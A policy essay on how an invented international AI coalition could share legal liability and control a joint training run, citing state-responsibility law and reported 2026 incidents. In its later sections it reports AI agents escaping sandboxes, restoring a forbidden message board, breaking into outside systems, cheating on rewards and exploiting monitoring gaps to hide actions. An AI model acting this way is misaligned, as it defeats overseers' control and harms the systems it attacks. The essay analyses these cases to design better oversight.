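The ITER Agreement, which governs an international nuclear fusion project, requires an earlier review. Under Garant's *Article 24*, the agreement initially lasts 35 years, and a committee must start considering an extension at least eight years before it expires. In a 100-day run, the same proportion would mean starting the review by day 77, when C's departure would set the run back by only four days. ITER's director-general chairs the committee, an arrangement that would be unwise in a coalition that may want to replace its operator.

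An AI coalition should instead finish its renegotiation before it starts any run much larger than the last, because A still needs its partners' chips then. It could also agree that A's vote falls to 40 per cent automatically if the talks fail, so A gains nothing by stalling. The partners would still need to keep their chips at home and uncommitted until A signed.

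## Who is legally responsible for what the operator does

A state that stays in the coalition and keeps a say in the project may be legally responsible for what the operator does. Under international law, this depends on *attribution*, the rules for deciding who an act legally belongs to. Many of these rules depend on who controlled the act. The vetoes, inspectors and switches that let a contributing state restrain the operator could therefore make that state liable for the operator's mistakes, so a cautious government lawyer might advise a minister to ask for fewer of them.

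### A break-in

Suppose the operator in the invented coalition finishes the model and uses it as an agent to research health policy. While looking for figures, the agent breaks into the health ministry of F, a state outside the coalition, much as an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal. The agent runs on chips in B. F spends $90 million on repairs and wants to know which government should pay.

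F has to show that the break-in counts as the act of a particular state or international organisation, and that it breached that body's duties under international law. The second point is uncertain, because governments disagree about whether entering another government's computers always breaches international law. Suppose this break-in did breach it, because it also disabled hospital systems.

The existing rules concern people, companies and public bodies, and no international court appears to have applied them to an AI agent. The simplest approach would be to treat the agent as a tool and attribute its acts to whoever was using it. This approach seems likely to prevail, but that is an inference, as is every application of these rules to AI below.

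### The rules for states

The main rules come from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, which explains them in *State responsibility* (2001). Lawyers generally accept all but a few of these rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

A state is legally responsible for its own organs, such as ministries and armed forces, even if they disobey orders. Two Mexican officers once tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their official position.

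Article 6 covers an organ that one state lends to another. The borrowing state alone is responsible for the organ's acts if the organ exercises the borrowing state's public powers under that state's exclusive direction. A British consul temporarily running France's consulate in Persia lost some papers, and an arbitrator held that Britain was not responsible. If both states give the organ instructions, its acts can count as acts of both.

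Under **Article 8**, the acts of private people and companies count as a state's only if those people or companies were following its instructions or acting under its direction or control. The leading case concerns the contras, rebels whom the United States financed and equipped in Nicaragua in the 1980s. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did. Responsibility for the contras' abuses would have required *effective control* of the particular operations in which they committed them.

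In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test called *overall control*. It requires a state to help plan and supervise an armed group's operations, but not to direct each one. The Commission points out that the tribunal was answering a different question, whether a conflict was international. In 2007 the International Court of Justice kept to the effective control test when it decided Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia.

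**Article 16** covers a state that helps another state to break the law. The helper must know the circumstances that make the act unlawful, and the act must be one that would also have been unlawful for the helper. In the same Bosnian case, the court treated this rule as customary international law. Its exact scope is less clear, because the article mentions only knowledge, while the Commission's commentary adds that the helper must intend to make the unlawful act easier. A government that suspected its money would support an unlawful act, but sent it anyway, might be liable under the article's wording but not under the commentary.

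Under Article 47, several states can be responsible for the same act. The victim may claim against any of them but cannot recover more than its loss in total. The article does not specify whether one state must pay for the whole loss or only a share.

### The rules for international organisations

The International Law Commission wrote a second set of rules, the *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011), for bodies that states create by treaty and that have their own legal personality.

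Article 7 deals with organs that a state lends to an organisation, such as soldiers on a UN mission. If the state has handed them over completely, their acts count as the organisation's. Usually the state has kept some authority, such as the power to discipline them. Their acts then count as the organisation's if the organisation had effective control over the particular conduct.

Article 61 is meant to stop states from using an organisation to avoid their own duties. A member is responsible if it takes advantage of the organisation's powers in a field to cause it to do something the member had promised not to do, whether or not the organisation itself broke the law. But the member must have meant to avoid its duty, so an unforeseen result of a vote would not count.

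These rules have less authority than those for states. The International Law Commission concedes that several rest on limited practice, partly because organisations seldom appear before international courts. Critics object that the Commission followed the state rules too closely. Pellet (2013), in *International Organizations Are Definitely Not States*, recalls that the British lawyer Ian Brownlie warned against easy analogies but still thought the Commission should not ignore its earlier work.

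Article 7 has had more support in court than most of the other articles. In a 2007 British case, both sides accepted that it stated the governing principle. Judges have disagreed mainly about what counts as control.

### Behrami and Saramati: ultimate authority

The European Court of Human Rights decided two cases from Kosovo together in 2007. In *Behrami*, an undetonated cluster bomb had gone off, killing one boy and badly injuring his brother. Their family blamed French troops for failing to clear it. In *Saramati*, a man complained that the NATO-led force in Kosovo, KFOR, had detained him unlawfully.

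The court asked whether the UN Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" and delegated only operational command. It found that the Council had, because the Council had authorised the missions and defined their powers, so the court attributed the conduct to the UN. The court could not hear either case because the UN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

The International Law Commission lists 13 publications, including Marko Milanović and Tatjana Papić's "As Bad as It Gets", which argue that the court did not apply effective control as the Commission had meant it. The main objection is that a body can hold ultimate authority without taking any part in the act. The Security Council neither decided to detain Saramati nor directed the soldiers who detained him. The result also suited the states that had supplied troops, because the victims could sue neither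 those states nor the UN in Strasbourg.

The UN did not want the responsibility the court had given it. In 2008 its Secretary-General wrote that the UN would be responsible only to the extent of its "effective operational control".

A court that applied the *Behrami* test to an AI coalition might hold the governing board responsible for nearly everything the operator did, if the board had authorised the project and kept the right to recall the operator. The states whose staff ran the agent might not be responsible for any of it.

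### Al-Jedda: exclusive British control

British troops held Hilal Al-Jedda without trial in Basra, Iraq, where the Security Council had authorised a multinational force. Britain argued that his detention was attributable to the UN. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected this argument in 2007, and in 2011 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously attributed the detention to Britain.

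The European court found that the Security Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the troops. British forces alone ran the building where they held the detainee. Britain therefore lost under either test, so the judgment does not show that the court had abandoned the test it used in *Behrami*. Under the judgment, a state cannot pass responsibility to an international body merely because that body authorised its actions.

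### Nuhanović: more than one body may be responsible

The third case arose from the Srebrenica massacre of July 1995. A Dutch battalion was serving there in the UN's peacekeeping force. After Bosnian Serb forces took the town, the battalion made three Bosnian Muslim men leave its compound, and Serb forces killed them. Relatives, including the UN interpreter Hasan Nuhanović, sued the Netherlands.

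A Dutch district court dismissed the claims in 2008. It attributed the battalion's acts to the UN, and would have decided otherwise only if the Dutch government had told the battalion to ignore UN orders. The appeal court took a broader view in 2011 and found that the Netherlands had effective control, partly because the government could have prevented the men's removal.

The Dutch Supreme Court upheld that result in September 2013. It held that the government did not need to have overruled the UN to have effective control, and that the same act can be attributed to both a state and the UN. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether the UN also had effective control. The Commission also accepts dual attribution, though it does not expect it to be common.

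Of the three judgments, this one matters most for oversight, because under it a state can no longer avoid responsibility simply by showing that someone else was in command. But it binds only Dutch courts, and the facts were unusual. The town had fallen, and the Dutch government was directly involved in the evacuation, a much larger role than holding a veto it had never used.

Other peacekeeping cases suggest that consulting a national government has legal consequences. In Somalia in the early 1990s, several national contingents consulted their governments before carrying out the UN commander's orders, and a UN inquiry found that he did not effectively control them. A Belgian court attributed to Belgium its commander's decision to abandon a camp full of refugees in Kigali in April 1994, although he was serving in a UN mission. The calls home and red cards described earlier may therefore shift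 responsibility from a coalition to a national government, at least for the decisions on which that government is consulted.

### If the operator is a company under contract

F would have the weakest claim against a state if a company ran the project. A could fund the entire project and still not be legally responsible for the break-in, just as the United States was not held responsible for everything done by the contras it funded. Owning the company would not be enough to make A responsible either. When Iran's state oil company took over a firm's property, an international tribunal declined to attribute the seizure to Iran because nothing showed that the government had used its ownership to direct it.

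F would have to show either that A ordered the break-in or directed the operation in which it happened, or that A's law had given the company public powers and the company was using them at the time. *State responsibility* gives the example of a railway company with its own police, where the state answers for the company's policing but not for its ticket sales. Research on health policy looks more like selling tickets than policing. If A's law had authorised the company to carry out cyber operations against criminals, and the agent attacked F during one of them, A would probably be responsible even if the company had exceeded its instructions.

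The other members would be even less likely to be held responsible, because Article 16 applies only to helping a state. If the break-in was the company's own act, B did not help any state break the law.

B could still be responsible for its own failure to warn F. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania. Another state had apparently laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew or should have known about them and did not warn the ships. By analogy, B might have to warn F if B's staff saw an attack coming from their data centre. It remains unsettled how far such a duty extends to traffic in a private data centre.

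F could also sue the company under national law, which the Commission's articles do not cover. The suit's success would depend on A's courts and how much money the company had.

### If the operator is an agency of A

The law is much clearer for an agency, because it is part of the state. State A would be responsible for the break-in even if it had forbidden the agency to enter foreign systems. A court would probably reject the excuse that the agent disobeyed its instructions, since a state cannot use that excuse for its officers.

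B, C and D face more legal risk than they would if the operator were a company. The Commission's examples of unlawful help include financing an activity and providing an essential facility, and B, C and D do both. However, a state that gives aid does not normally take on the risk that the recipient will misuse it. If the members believed that they were supporting health research, they would not be responsible. If B knew that A was about to attack F and kept its data centre running for that purpose, B would probably be responsible.

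The American bombing of Libya in 1986 is a partial precedent. Some of the aircraft took off from British bases, and Libya held Britain partly responsible. Britain replied that the raid was lawful self-defence. It did not rely on the argument that lending a base is harmless, and B would be unwise to rely on a similar argument.

The members' votes could also affect who is responsible. If all five approved a cyber operation against F, the agency would be acting on their joint instructions, and F could reasonably treat the operation as an act of all five. A vote to let the agent do research would not have the same effect.

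If C's engineers are civil servants on loan, their private reports to the ministry should not make C responsible, because they are giving the ministry information, not taking instructions from it. That would change if the ministry began to tell them what to do.

F would probably claim against A first. Australia was in A's position when it administered the Pacific island of Nauru for itself, Britain and New Zealand. Nauru sued Australia alone over the damage from phosphate mining, and the International Court of Justice let the case proceed. Australia then settled for a sum equal to the full claim, and the other two governments later agreed to contribute. The court never decided whether Australia would have owed the whole amount.

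The court might never hear a claim against B alone. It will not rule on one state's responsibility if it must first decide whether an absent state broke the law. To show that B gave unlawful help, F would have to show that A acted unlawfully, so A could stop the case by refusing to take part.

### If the operator is an international organisation

The organisation would be responsible for what its own staff do, and probably for what a contractor does too. The Commission defines an organisation's "agent" as any person or entity that the organisation has charged with carrying out one of its functions. A company that trained and ran the model for the organisation would seem to fit that definition. So an organisation could be responsible for the company's conduct in a case where a state using the same company would not be.

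The members would generally not be liable for the organisation's debts or unlawful acts. When the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments, failed to pay its debts in the 1980s, British judges found no rule of international law that made its members pay them. The International Law Commission takes the view that members are not generally responsible for an organisation's unlawful acts either, and that a member does not become responsible merely by acting in accordance with the organisation's rules. B could therefore vote and pay its contributions with less legal risk than if it helped an agency of A.

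There are several ways around this protection. If B's officials ran its data centre for the organisation, Article 7 would apply to them, and the organisation would probably be responsible for the jobs it sent. But if the organisation ordered the agent to stop and B told its officials to keep the agent running, B would be responsible for what followed. A state that lends only chips has lent no organ, so it is doubtful that Article 7 would apply.

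If A had promised F in a treaty not to enter F's government systems, but deliberately got the organisation to enter them instead, Article 61 would make A responsible. The European Court of Human Rights has developed a related idea for its own convention, that states transferring powers to an organisation must make sure people still have equivalent protection of their rights. The court stated or applied this idea in the three cases the Commission cites, which involved the European Space Agency, the European Community and NATO, but did not find that the states had failed to ensure that protection.

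Finally, members are responsible if they have accepted responsibility towards the victim or led it to rely on them. In a dispute with Westland Helicopters, arbitrators pointed out that members' constant support for an organisation had encouraged outsiders to trust it. F would struggle to make that argument unless it had dealt with the coalition before the break-in.

An organisation gives contributing states the best legal protection, but it may leave F with a claim against a body that has no money. If F knows this in advance, it has good reason to oppose the project.

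### Do the rules reward states for looking away?

States have some incentive not to monitor the operator, because a state that does not know what its aid is for is not responsible under Article 16. D could decline to read the operator's reports, and if the agent later attacked F, D could truthfully say it had not known. B inspected the traffic, so it might have received a warning and would then have to explain why it did nothing.

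The Dutch appeal court's reasoning makes the problem worse, because the court treated the ability to prevent an act as evidence of control. On that reasoning, a state with a shutdown switch would look more responsible than one without. A threshold key would create less legal risk for each holder, because a state that needs three others to block decryption cannot prevent an act alone.

A tribunal went the other way in a dispute about a man named Brown. It refused to hold Britain responsible for what the South African Republic had done to him, even though Britain claimed a form of authority over that state. *State responsibility* concludes from such cases that a power to interfere is not enough to make a state responsible if the state did not use it. These older cases concern dependent states, so a modern court might not follow them for an AI project. But they are consistent with the contras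 judgment, which also required control of the operation itself.

A host also cannot rely on ignorance as a defence. Albania was responsible if it *should* have known about the mines, and a court could apply the same standard to B. If other operators' agents have broken into foreign systems and B never checks its own data centre, B cannot easily claim that it had no reason to expect a break-in from there.

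A state's legal risk probably depends more on how it uses its powers over the operator than on how many it has. Reading logs and refusing jobs are fairly safe, because neither makes the operator's acts the state's own. Giving the operator orders is riskier. The riskiest course is to let an attack continue when the state knows about it and could stop it. A government should therefore be wary of having a shut-off switch if nobody on duty is authorized to use it.

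Contributing states have a legal reason to avoid steering the operator's daily work, but only a weak one to give up inspections and vetoes. States like D have the strongest incentive not to find out what the operator is doing, because their territory isn't involved and they could plausibly know nothing about it.

### What a treaty could do about it

The members can agree on different rules among themselves, but they cannot take away F's rights. Under the UN's standard agreement with countries that lend it troops, for example, the UN pays outsiders for damage, then may recover the money from the country whose troops caused it if they were grossly negligent or acted deliberately. The Commission notes that this governs only relations between the UN and that country, so a victim could still claim against whichever of them was responsible under the general rules.

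A coalition could copy this and pay F from a common fund. F would get its money without having to prove who controlled the agent, and the members could argue about blame afterwards. The fund would need enough money to cover a serious incident, and the members should keep it in a bank outside A, as with the reserve for refunds.

A stronger promise is *joint and several liability*, which would let F demand the full $90 million from any member. The 1972 convention on damage from space objects imposes this liability on two states whose objects collide and harm a third state. The two then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish fault. An AI treaty would also need a rule for dividing the cost. The last row is based on the assumption that A was 80 per cent at fault and B, which had ignored a warning, 20 per cent.

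| Final share of F's $90 million | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $18m | $18m | $18m | $18m | $18m |
| By chips | $54m | $22.5m | $13.5m | None | None |
| By fault | $72m | $18m | None | None | None |

Equal shares are easy to calculate but give no member a reason to be careful. Dividing the cost by chips seems fair to small contributors, though D and E would pay nothing even if they had voted for a reckless release. Dividing it by fault gives the best incentives, with equal shares as a fallback when the evidence is missing. A small state might still refuse to join, because if A did not pay, C could have to pay the whole bill and then try to recover $72 million from a much more powerful government.

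The members could limit that danger by making their liability *subsidiary*, so that F must first claim from the organisation and can claim from them only what remains unpaid. The Commission presumes that members intend this when they accept responsibility for an organisation's acts. Capping each member's share would also help, although F would bear any loss above the cap unless the operator had insurance.

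The treaty could also reverse members' incentive to avoid oversight. It could provide that inspecting the project, receiving reports or ordering a pause never counts as fault, and that the other members will reimburse a state that has to pay a victim because it did these things. A member that skipped its required inspections would pay a larger share. These rules would not bind F or a court hearing F's claim, but they would cover most of what a careful government had to pay because of its oversight.

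An indemnity like this is worth little if A can refuse to pay it. The treaty should send disputes about payment to arbitrators whose decisions bind every member, the kind of protection Turkey lacked in the F-35 programme. It could also let F bring its claim to these arbitrators, so that A could not block a case against B by refusing to take part.

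## The controls applied to one shared training run

The invented coalition has settled who pays if something goes wrong, and its 100-day run can begin. Reserved decisions need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the members. Member A therefore needs three of its four partners to pass a decision, and any two partners can block one. The members still have to choose which questions to vote on and what happens to the run while they deliberate.

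### Six decisions in one run

The second column shows who would decide if the treaty had no rule on the point.

| Decision | Who decides by default | What a contributing state must know by then | What would let it refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the training plan (before day 1) | The operator, with A's consent | The run's purpose, size and length, and who gets the model | Keeping its chips and money |
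| Set rules for the model's behaviour (before day 1) | The operator's researchers | The written rules, and the tasks that training will reward | A reserved vote on the rules |
| Continue at each checkpoint | The operator | Recent test results, incidents, and what each site's chips have done | A vote without which the run stops; otherwise only withdrawing its own chips |
| Respond to a dangerous-capability test | The operator | The full results, and a threshold agreed in advance | An automatic pause that only a vote can end |
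| Use the model inside the project | The operator, unless A's government intervenes | Which copies are running, for whom, and with what tools | A reserved vote on internal use |
| Release the model | The operator and A | The safeguards, who gets access, and whether the weights leave the project | A reserved vote, plus a threshold key if nobody has a readable copy |

The partners have the most bargaining power before day 1, because they can still stay out. But there is no model to test yet, so they should use that power to secure votes for later.

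The written rules for the model's behaviour are only part of what shapes the model. These rules seem easy to vote on, and MacAskill's plan treats their fundamental parts as a major decision. But reinforcement learning, usually a late stage of training, also shapes the model. The model attempts tasks in simulated environments and earns a reward when it appears to succeed, so it may learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward.

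Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how common such faults can be. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems. It also found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about environments that were flawed. As an experiment, it gave a model extra training on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it had not misbehaved to that degree before.

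A state that had approved excellent written rules would not have known about any of this, so C should ask for a list of the flagged environments and the reason for each warning that the operator's staff dismissed.

Reinforcement learning also affects when the members should vote. During this stage a model practises using tools and working through long tasks, so a copy from day 30 may reveal little about how the finished model will act. One vote should come just before this stage and another during it. A partner's vote still counts in full by then, even though it has lost most of the leverage it had from threatening to remove its chips.

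The members also need to decide which **test results** should stop the run. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. For example, a model has Critical capability in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

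OpenAI applied this definition to its own model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level. A coalition that waited for the same degree of certainty could let a quarter of its training run pass before it acted, so its treaty should require a pause as soon as the testers cannot rule the danger out. It should also fix the threshold, because a company can rewrite its own framework.

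Partner governments could do some of the testing. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI describes voluntary agreements with the American and British government institutes that test AI. The American institute found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that succeeded about half the time. The British agreement shows that an American company will let a foreign government test its models, but a coalition should make such access compulsory.

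Good test results would still not prove that a model was safe. After Anthropic's models broke into outside systems, the company acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe.

**Use inside the project** needs a separate vote. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model that drove most of the July break-in was a research model that the company never intended to release. Members who could vote only on releases would have had no say over its use.

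A's government can also intervene at this stage, as the American order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. Willison (2026) quotes the company's statement that the order arrived at 5:21 pm, gave no detailed explanation of the security concern, and applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the company announced the same day, 12 June, that it had disabled both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company cut off all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

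A similar order from A would shut B's and C's seconded engineers out of the model they were helping to train. B and C should get export licences for these engineers before the run starts, along with a promise that A will give notice before revoking any.

The members can approve a **release** in stages. OpenAI planned to offer Astra generally but at first limit its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. The members could likewise approve general access first and decide later on the riskiest functions.

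### Military limits, applied to chips

The closest equivalent of *operational control* is authority to carry out one named training plan. B might lend its 25,000 chips for the joint model only, until day 110, up to a limit of 2.5 million chip-days. The operator could arrange the work as it liked within those limits, but it would need B's permission to train a second model or extend the run after a disappointing result.

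The end date would also protect B if the coalition changed. If C left on day 20, the remaining chips would not finish the work until about day 114. The operator would then have to ask B for more time, and B could attach conditions.

A *caveat* would ban certain uses of a state's chips, but it works less well for chips than it did for troops. *NATO at War* takes two examples from *Fiasco*, Thomas Ricks's 2006 book on the Iraq war. Thailand did not let its battalion leave camp. Japanese troops could not guard their own perimeter and relied on the Dutch to do it. These limits burdened allies, but they kept the Thai and Japanese soldiers out of activities their governments wanted to avoid.

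Suppose C bans military use of its chips. The operator trains a general model on all 100,000 chips, and A then uses its own machines to adapt the model for its army. C's chips have never processed a military document, but they did 15 per cent of the computing for the model that A's army now uses. Nobody can remove C's contribution, because every site's results affect the same weights. The others would have to train the model again without C's chips, which would take 118 days.

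The ban therefore has to cover the model and any later version of it. Such a ban is much harder to obtain because it also binds A, so A has to agree to it. Germany, by contrast, did not need anyone's consent to keep its soldiers in northern Afghanistan. C can make the ban a condition of joining, but it cannot impose one halfway through the run, and it would struggle to check what A's army did with its copy of the model.

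A caveat on chips works better once training is over, because different data centres can serve different users. C can refuse military requests on its machines while A accepts them on its own. C's staff and electricity are then not used for military work, but the model C helped to train still is.

In this run, a *red card* is a refusal at a checkpoint. B can stop the model only if its refusal binds everyone, because if B just withdraws its own chips, the others will finish the model more slowly.

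Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a practice that fits this case better than the military one. Before a rocket launch, the controllers ask each station whether it is ready, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. A shared model is more like a rocket than an army, because it can't be launched in part. But the people at the stations all want the launch to succeed, while a coalition member might refuse in order to win a better deal. Requiring two partners to refuse together is a reasonable precaution against that.

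### How quickly the operators stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training or testing in 2026. Their experience suggests that companies can stop quickly once they recognise a problem, but both took much longer to recognise one.

OpenAI's agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May. After a security alert on 19 July, the company began stopping the tests involved that same day. On 20 July it linked the activity to the Hugging Face break-in, and on 21 July it told the public. It had therefore taken almost eight weeks to understand the problem. A coalition that voted within three days would add little to such a delay, but it would need much better monitoring.

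Restarting before anyone understands what went wrong can be as dangerous as stopping too late. In early July the agents' activity knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services. The company removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests. Its engineers had fixed faults in the software without realising what the agents were doing with it. By 8 July the agents had restored their forbidden message board, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

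After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it trained and tested on a smaller scale, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted the large run on 28 August. A coalition could use a similar partial pause to keep some of its chips working while the members decided.

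Anthropic publicly took a different view. In mid-August it maintained that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The two companies faced different facts, so this doesn't show that either was wrong. But it suggests that if the operator alone decided when to stop, a coalition's safety would depend heavily on which operator it chose.

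In February, Anthropic also threw away three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after it showed signs of cheating to earn rewards. The engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and changed the training environments. This correction was cheap and sensible, but the company didn't disclose it publicly until the end of August. Members of a coalition would want to hear of such a step within a day or so, because a series of them could show that the operator was struggling to control the model.

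In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to pause training to 25 September. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI later said the pause lasted 11 days, which would put its start at about 20 September.

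During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its restricted systems. Some escaped by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, which the company then fixed. It resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. A coalition should have someone outside the operator check such repairs before training resumes.

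The companies made all these decisions themselves, and their accounts do not mention asking a government before they stopped or restarted. In August a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In September OpenAI warned the federal agencies whose websites its agents had probed. If even the operator's home government depends on voluntary notice, foreign partners need a contract that requires the operator to inform them.

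They also cannot count on the lead state to want a pause. While OpenAI's training was on hold, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

### Should the run stop or continue by default?

Intelsat's 60-day deadlock rule would take up 60 per cent of a 100-day run, so the coalition needs a rule for what happens to the run in the meantime. Under the two-thirds rule, the default often decides the outcome:

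| Situation at a checkpoint | Continue unless members vote to stop | Stop unless members vote to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Only C objects | Continues | Continues |
| B and C object | Continues | Stops |
| All four partners object | Continues | Stops |
| The members lack the test results and will not vote | Continues | Stops |

*A default of continuing* favours A. The partners have only 40 per cent of the votes, so they cannot stop the run even if all four agree. The operator also gains from late or confusing reports, because training goes on while the members ask questions. But no partner can threaten to stop the run to win concessions, and a breakdown in communications does not leave 100,000 chips idle.

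*A default of stopping* reverses these incentives. The operator has to deliver its report on time and persuade its partners, but the partners can exploit this. D and E, which have no chips in the run, could hold it up until they got cheaper access, and each day of delay would cost about $13 million.

A conditional rule would reduce both problems. If the operator delivers a full report on time, test results stay below the agreed threshold and the auditor finds no unauthorised use, the run could continue after at most five days of argument. If any of these conditions fails, the run would stay stopped until the members voted to resume it. The operator could then keep the run going by being open, and D and E could delay it only briefly without evidence. The auditor should not answer to A, because its judgement of whether a report is complete could determine whether the run continues.

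A decision rule fixed in advance can also work much faster than a vote by ministers. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by a preset amount. OpenAI now has a similar rule for serious alerts from its monitoring system. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A coalition could write the same rule into the operator's contract and have its auditor check that the staff follow it.

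OpenAI estimates that such monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it watches. An operator behind schedule would have a reason to cut the monitoring unless the contract protected the computing power it uses.

The members should also practise stopping the run. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Halting the whole run for an hour in the first week would show whether the site managers recognise the order and whether the run restarts properly. This would cost the coalition about half a million dollars in lost computing.

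The members can set a firmer default for internal use and release. Each new internal use should wait until they approve it, except for the tests they need for the vote, and release should also wait for their approval. Waiting loses some useful work and revenue, but the chips training the model can keep running.

### Would several vetoes make the coalition too slow?

MacAskill, who favours an international project, accepts that it would probably be more bureaucratic than an American one. It could fall behind its competitors or make incompetent decisions that let AI escape human control. This objection is strongest if a rival is only a few weeks behind, because the coalition would lose its lead by waiting and the rival might take fewer precautions.

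He proposes reserving only a few decisions and leaving the rest to a simple majority. In the hypothetical coalition, the members would approve the plan and the behaviour rules before training starts, and the release after it ends. A delay at either stage might mean losing customers or falling behind competitors, but the members could rent out the chips or use them for other work. Only the votes during the run would interrupt training.

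If there were three such votes, each with a 20 per cent chance of deadlock and a five-day limit, the expected delay would be three days, or about $39 million of computing. Deadlock at all three would delay the run by 15 days. The odds are invented, and the limit would not apply if a test had crossed the threshold, but the estimate suggests that a few votes with short deadlines need not ruin the schedule.

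OpenAI lost more time than that without any foreign vetoes. Its two pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, add up to 25 days in less than three months, although it kept some other work going. A coalition would need similar safety pauses and would also lose time to political disagreements. But some of the votes would probably concern the incidents that caused the pauses, so the delays would partly overlap.

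MacAskill also wants the project to be large enough to withstand delays. He suggests making training runs three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be and having members ban frontier training outside the project. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a run three times the size of its rivals' would be about eight months ahead of the trend. A 15-day delay would use up little of that lead. But more computing power does not guarantee an equally large lead in capability, and a ban among members would not stop a rival elsewhere.

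The invented coalition has no such advantage. Its 100,000 chips are no more than OpenAI used for Astra, so 15 days could matter a lot. Its members should still keep the votes, because without them they would be helping to build a model they could not control. But they would have good reason to limit how many votes they hold and to keep the deadlines short.

More participants also make *secrets* harder to keep, and tests for dangerous capabilities create some new secrets. During OpenAI's tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in widely used browser software. OpenAI began reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers, but until the maintainers fixed them, anyone who saw the full results could have used the flaws in an attack. A coalition that sent such results to five governments would be giving their intelligence services the means to carry out such attacks.

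Ministers can vote without those details if they know that the model crossed the threshold, how confident the testers are, and whether the safeguards held. One technical official from each member could inspect the full results on the operator's premises and advise their minister. Any of the five officials could still leak the details, but the operator would at least know who had seen the flaws and could withhold the attack code until the maintainers had repaired the software.
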